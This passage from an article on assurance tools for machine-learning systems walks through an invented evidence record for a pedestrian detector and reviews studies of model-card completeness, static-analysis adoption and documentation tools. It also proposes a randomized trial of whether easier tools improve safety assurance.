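The evidence that MLTE helps its users comes almost entirely from its developers. Maffey and colleagues presented the idea with short code samples in 2023 and planned to interview practitioners. Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024) stated that the Army centre used MLTE to develop models, with "very positive feedback and results". The slides give no numbers and do not identify who was asked. All 22 respondents to the survey by Lewis and colleagues agreed that testing a wider range of qualities reveals more problems before production. That supports the list of qualities, but the respondents were not evaluating MLTE, and the researchers still list a user study as a next step.

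MLTE is the better starting point for a team without written requirements, because it gets the right people to agree on some. pyAC suits a team that already has a safety engineer and an assurance case but needs to supply the evidence.

### One complete evidence record

The record below combines fields from both tools with fields they lack. It continues the invented example of the pedestrian detector that got worse at dusk after the team corrected 500 labels. The team has since added dusk images, retrained the network and tested it on 500 new encounters.

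| Field | Entry | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Record | E-208, version 1 | Tool |
| Hazard | H-3: the car does not brake for a pedestrian | Safety engineer |
| Requirement | R-31, version 4: detect at least 90 per cent of encounters with pedestrians at dusk | Safety engineer |
| Claim | C-12: the detector is good enough at dusk | Safety engineer |
| Scenario | A pedestrian in view of the front camera, at dusk, on a road within the ODD | Safety engineer and data scientist |
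| Measure | Share of encounters in which the detector reports the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop | Safety engineer and data scientist |
| Pass limit | At least 462 of 500 encounters | Data scientist |
| Reason for the limit | If the true rate were 90 per cent or lower, the detector would reach 462 less than 5 per cent of the time | Data scientist |
| Test data | "Dusk test", version 3, fingerprint 5d20; separate encounters in towns that do not appear in the training data | Tool; data scientist adds the description |
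| Overlap check | No near-duplicates of training images found | Tool |
| Model | Training run 431, weights fingerprint 7c1e | Tool |
| Scoring code | Version a94f, with a list of libraries | Tool |
| Computer | Test server, not the car's own computer | Tool |
| Result | 468 of 500 detected (93.6 per cent): pass | Tool |
| Earlier attempts | Run 419: 445 of 500 on version 2 of the test data, fail | Tool |
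| Details | A result for every encounter, with the images of all 32 misses | Tool |
| Known weaknesses | In 19 of the 32 misses, a parked car partly hid the pedestrian | Data scientist |
| Conclusion | Supports C-12 for the trained model; the converted model needs its own record | Data scientist |
| Stale if | The requirement, ODD, test data, weights, scoring code or libraries change | Tool |
| Review | Accepted on 14 May 2026 by a safety engineer outside the training team | Reviewer |

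The tool fills in some of the twenty fields, and people write most of the others only once. If the team retrains the model and can still use the same test data, they have to rewrite only the known weaknesses, the conclusion and the review. The tool carries over the hazard, requirement and limit, and fills in the versions and results.

The entry on weaknesses deserves the most time. A safety engineer who reads only "93.6 per cent: pass" would have no reason to ask about parked cars. An engineer who also sees the 19 misses can ask whether the labelling guide told annotators to skip partly hidden people, and whether the radar also has trouble detecting someone behind a parked car. If the radar does, the claim that camera and radar seldom miss the same pedestrian needs to be checked again, even though this test passed.

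## Whether ease of use decides adoption

The evidence record for the pedestrian detector has twenty fields, and a team that finds them tedious may leave them blank or fill them in badly. It is tempting to conclude that ML teams will adopt assurance tools only if the tools are easy to use. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

- Ease of use is necessary: teams will not use a laborious tool.
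- Ease of use raises voluntary adoption: more teams choose a tool if it takes less effort.
- Ease of use improves the assurance itself: teams with an easier tool find more of the faults that matter.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, teams might quickly adopt a tool that writes a whole safety argument automatically, even if it doesn't help anyone find faults.

### Warnings that developers ignored and then fixed

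The most striking evidence that ease of use affects adoption comes from Infer, Facebook's static analyser, which looks for bugs in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* recounts that the company first ran Infer every night on all the code of its Android app. Infer's makers looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none. When the makers had Infer comment on each code change during review instead, the fix rate rose to over 70 per cent, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms, which they thought was below 20 per cent, had not changed. Facebook put the fix rate at around 80 per cent when it released Infer to the public.

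Developers gave two explanations, one about effort and the other about whether the report is relevant. Switching from one problem to another takes mental effort, and an issue on a nightly list may go to someone who has never worked on that code.

This before-and-after account comes from the tool's makers, and other things changed along with the timing. The nightly list covered the whole app, including old bugs users had apparently put up with, while the comments normally covered only bugs the developer had just introduced. Colleagues could also see the comments. The difference is too large to be luck, but we can't tell how much of it came from convenience.

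Lists of alarms can work when it is someone's job to deal with them. Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security bugs, also lets security engineers search and sort its alarms outside code review, and staff act on more than 80 per cent of its reports.

Google had a similar experience, which Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described in 2018. In 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from a Java analyser. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44 per cent of them, but fixed only 16 per cent. Google later moved such warnings into code review. It also began to count a warning as a false alarm if the developer saw it and did not act on it, even if the warning was technically correct. It aimed to keep these false alarms below 10 per cent of the warnings in code review.

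ML teams also face false alarms from monitors that watch for changes in a model's inputs. Nirujan and colleagues cite research in which badly adjusted monitors raised so many alarms that some teams ignored them or switched them off. Teams could do the same with a tool that marks test results as out of date if it reacts to trivial edits. But Google's 10 per cent limit on false alarms may be too strict for a warning about a car's brakes, because a missed warning could do far more harm than a few wasted minutes. Facebook likewise tolerates more false alarms about security than about coding style.

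### Usefulness and ease of use

In 1989, the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published two studies of why people use computer programs. He asked 152 people how useful and how easy to use they found four office programs, and how much they used them or expected to use them.

| | Correlation with usefulness | Correlation with ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| Current use, as users reported it | 0.63 | 0.45 |
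| Future use, as users predicted it | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Usefulness and ease of use were both associated with more use, but usefulness was the stronger predictor. Once Davis controlled for usefulness, ease of use had little separate effect. He suggested that ease matters mainly because people find an easier program more useful.

The same people rated the programs and reported their own use, which can inflate correlations. The programs also helped the people who used them, whereas with an assurance tool, a data scientist does much of the work and a safety engineer gets much of the benefit. Making the work easier doesn't change that, so the tool also has to help the data scientist, such as by immediately showing which training run produced a figure a manager asks about.

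The tools that teams adopt fit this explanation. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026) examined 969 Python projects that import at least one of eight frameworks for building and running ML systems. As Nirujan and colleagues summarise the results, developers adopted lightweight experiment trackers far more than tools for detecting drift or checking models after release. A tracker is useful from the first day, but it is also easier to install, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of usefulness on adoption from the effect of ease.

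Installing a tool also doesn't guarantee that developers keep the evidence it produces. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining models. The developers mostly logged training scores and system performance, and rarely saved the fairness or privacy results.

### What model authors leave blank

Model cards show what people document when documentation is voluntary. A model card is a short description of a model, including its intended uses, test results and limitations. Hugging Face provides instructions and examples for the cards on its site but doesn't check their content.

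Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. About 43 per cent, or 32,111, had a card. The researchers searched the cards for keywords to see which sections the authors had filled in:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
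| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The last row contains the best evidence in the study that less effort leads to more documentation. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to come from two model-building tools that write the section automatically. People wrote only about 97, found in 0.3 per cent of all cards. But these sections report carbon emissions, which a program can estimate. Hugging Face's user research found that authors consider limitations and uses the hardest sections to write, and no program can measure those.

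A lack of reasons to write model cards probably mattered more than a lack of time. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, taking an average of 40 minutes per card. All 42 models were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face, so their developers had skipped less than an hour's work on something that many people used. The cards' writer was a Hugging Face employee with a research background, and an ordinary developer might need longer, especially to run new tests.

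A good model card may bring its author more users. Liang and colleagues added cards to a group of models, then compared those models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models. They reported a moderate increase.

More models have cards now. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported that 67 per cent had one, with a median length of about 238 words. But the sections that take thought are still often missing or copied. In *RiskRAG* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that only 14 per cent mentioned risks. Of those, 96 per cent had risk text identical to text in a set of 2,672 cards. Original risk text therefore appeared in only about 0.6 per cent of all cards. Some copying is reasonable, because a model adapted from another one may inherit its biases. But people usually adapt a model for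 a new purpose, which the copied text does not address.

Two smaller studies found fuller model cards. Over 90 per cent of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered evaluation metrics, though only about 20 per cent covered interpretability. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found keywords related to intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models, but a keyword shows only that a card mentions the subject. Popular models also had fuller cards in 2022.

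Automation can also fill in most of a form but leave the most important parts weak or empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. These are machine-readable lists of what a model consists of and where it came from. Every required field was complete, but the fields for limitations and safety risks were mostly weak or missing, because the program could only collect what the models' authors had already written.

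*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) checked 132 model documents, written by authors with different motives, for 22 kinds of information. Despite Hugging Face's guidance, the model cards on its site contained, on average, about as much of this information as GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. Companies, and GitHub authors who had chosen the model card format themselves, tended to include more. The samples were small, but they suggest that authors need a reason to write a good card as well as a convenient place to put it.

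### Prompts inside a notebook

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, which shows the sections of a model card beside a data scientist's notebook. It explains what belongs in each section, links the text to the relevant code and warns the author about empty sections before export. DocML puts documentation where data scientists already work, much as Facebook did with its warnings.

The researchers tested DocML on 16 people, randomly split into two groups of eight. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand, and one group also got the tool. Each person received a notebook and a poor model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The researchers did not tell participants that the card did not match the notebook in three places.

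| | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted inconsistencies fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

DocML seems to have drawn attention to ethics, a neglected subject, since all three people who wrote about it were in the group using the tool. But if the tool had no effect, that would still happen one time in ten. Seven of the eight DocML users used its links between text and code, while most of the other group struggled to find the right code. The links did not help DocML users correct more of the planted errors.

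The experiment can't show whether people would use DocML by choice. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly test the effect of prompts in a laboratory, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. Participants also had little time to learn the tool.

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, which fills in a risk report from existing model cards and records of real incidents. In a test with 50 developers, 74 per cent preferred its report to an ordinary card. In a second test, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models. With the RiskRAG reports, they gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously. This is good evidence that a better document helps its readers, but the researchers did not test whether the people who write such reports would keep using the tool or check its output.

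There is even less evidence for tools aimed directly at assurance, such as pyAC and MLTE.

### Teams that have no choice

Aviation shows that assurance methods can be adopted without being easy to use. Makers of airborne software do laborious assurance work because they need approval from the aviation authorities, and car suppliers do it because their customers require it.

In a 2000 study, Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis followed the introduction of new software at four organisations. Pressure from other people directly affected how much staff intended to use the software at the two organisations that required it, but had no significant direct effect at the two where use was voluntary.

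Practitioners in regulated industries often complain about their tools:

- Jinghui Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked with safety cases for a 2018 study. The interviewees found the cases useful for communication between specialists. They also described poor tools, a poor fit with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced staff.
- In 2016, Jose Luis de la Vara and colleagues published a survey of 97 practitioners about how they deal with changes to safety evidence. The work involved little automation, and insufficient tool support was the most common difficulty.

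These people already work under safety standards. Their answers show where better tools could save money, but not whether teams would use such tools if they didn't have to.

A requirement to produce records doesn't guarantee good ones. In a study of 26 organisations published in 2001, Bala Ramesh and Matthias Jarke found that those that kept trace links mainly because a customer or standard demanded them tended to record simple links. Organisations that saw traceability as part of good engineering also recorded the reasons for decisions. In 2013, Patrick Mäder and colleagues reported nine widespread problems with the trace links in ten submissions that medical-device makers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, even though the makers knew a regulator would read them.

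Most ML teams outside regulated industries have no such obligation. Nirujan and colleagues report that organisations may also lack clear ownership of responsible AI work or incentives to do it, and that managers may not be committed to it. A company can create its own obligation by refusing to release a model without an evidence record. This should get the records filed, but it also gives teams a reason to file them as quickly as possible.

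### When compliance takes no effort

A language model can fill in a model card very quickly. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), researchers had one fill in whole cards, including the intended uses and users. A team could do the same to pass a release check that rejects empty fields, even if nobody on the team had thought about the contents.

Generating documentation automatically makes a completed section weaker evidence that a team was careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of careful teams and 20 per cent of careless ones write a section on limitations by hand. If the two kinds of team are equally common, a completed section is three times as likely to come from a careful team as from a careless one. If a generator writes the section for every team, readers cannot infer from it which kind of team they are dealing with. A blank section is more informative,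 because it suggests that nobody has considered the question.

Trace links can lose their value in the same way. Suppose a tool proposes 400 links between requirements and tests. If an engineer needs 30 seconds to read each pair, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. With an "accept all" button, the engineer can finish in a second, and the report looks the same as if every link had been checked.

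A persuasive generated draft also makes it easier for reviewers to defer to it, and for safety case authors to find only support for the conclusion they want.

### Which effort to remove

Tool makers need to distinguish clerical effort from the effort of judging a claim. As a practical test, a task is clerical if two competent people with the same files couldn't reasonably give different answers. A program should do those tasks.

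| Clerical work for the tool | Judgement for a person |
|---|---|
| Copy the score and the exact versions into the record | Decide whether the score is good enough, given the hazard |
| List the results that a new labelling guide may affect | Decide whether to repeat a test or clear the warning |
| Display every pedestrian the detector missed | Work out what the missed pedestrians have in common |
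| Show a requirement next to the test linked to it | Decide whether the test would fail if the system broke the requirement |
| Report the hardware and training time | Name the uses for which nobody has tested the model |

The evidence on environmental impact and bills of materials fits this division. Programs filled in measurements and structure very well, but they could not supply limitations that nobody had worked out.

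A tool can help ensure that people still use their judgement. It can leave the fields in the right-hand column blank and let people mark them "not yet considered", so that an unfinished record is still accurate. It can ask reviewers to list their own concerns before showing them a generated draft. It can also omit the "accept all" button for links that support claims about serious hazards. For hazards that could cause only inconvenience, checking a sample of the links may be enough.

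Timing still matters. The best time to ask an engineer what a retrained detector's missed pedestrians have in common is when the results have just arrived and those cases are already on the screen. Asking three months later, when the assessor is due, would repeat the mistake of Facebook's nightly list. These inferences come from other kinds of tools and need testing on assurance work.

### The missing trial

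No controlled study appears to have shown that an easier assurance tool changes how many ML teams use it or how safe their systems are. The DocML experiment comes closest, but it lasted about an hour per person and measured neither long-term use nor safety.

A proper trial would assign whole teams at random, because colleagues share tools and habits. Half the teams would keep their current tools, and half would get a tool that removes the clerical work. Within each half, filing evidence records would be optional for some teams and required before each model release for the others. The trial should last at least a year, so that the novelty wears off and each team retrains its model several times.

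| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Ease of use is necessary | Whether teams with a release rule file genuine records even with the laborious tools |
| Ease of use raises voluntary adoption | How many teams without a release rule still file records at the end of the year, with each kind of tool |
| Ease of use improves the assurance | How many planted faults teams find with each kind of tool |

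For the last comparison, researchers would put 20 faults into a copy of each team's project, so that no fault could reach a real car. They might add test images that nearly duplicate training images, attach a result to the wrong weights, or remove part of a requirement. They could measure safety without waiting for accidents by testing each released model on dangerous scenarios that no team has seen. Assessors who don't know which tool a team used should judge the records.

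The trial would have to be large, with about 160 teams in all. If the easier tool raised voluntary use from 30 to 60 per cent of teams, the researchers would need about 40 teams with each kind of tool to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need another 80 teams under the release rule. The comparison using planted faults would need fewer teams, about 25 with each kind of tool, to detect a rise from 50 to 65 per cent of faults found, if results within a team are only slightly correlated.

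Few companies have 160 comparable ML teams, so the experiment would need several companies. A single company could run a smaller version by giving its teams the new tool in random order and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting.

The warning sign is that teams complete more records but find fewer faults. A tool maker who counted only records would mistake this for success.

A much cheaper experiment could test generated drafts before anyone builds them into a tool. Researchers would give all the engineers the same test results, which contain hidden problems. Half would start with a generated draft describing the model's weaknesses, and half with a blank page. Researchers would then count how many problems each group found.
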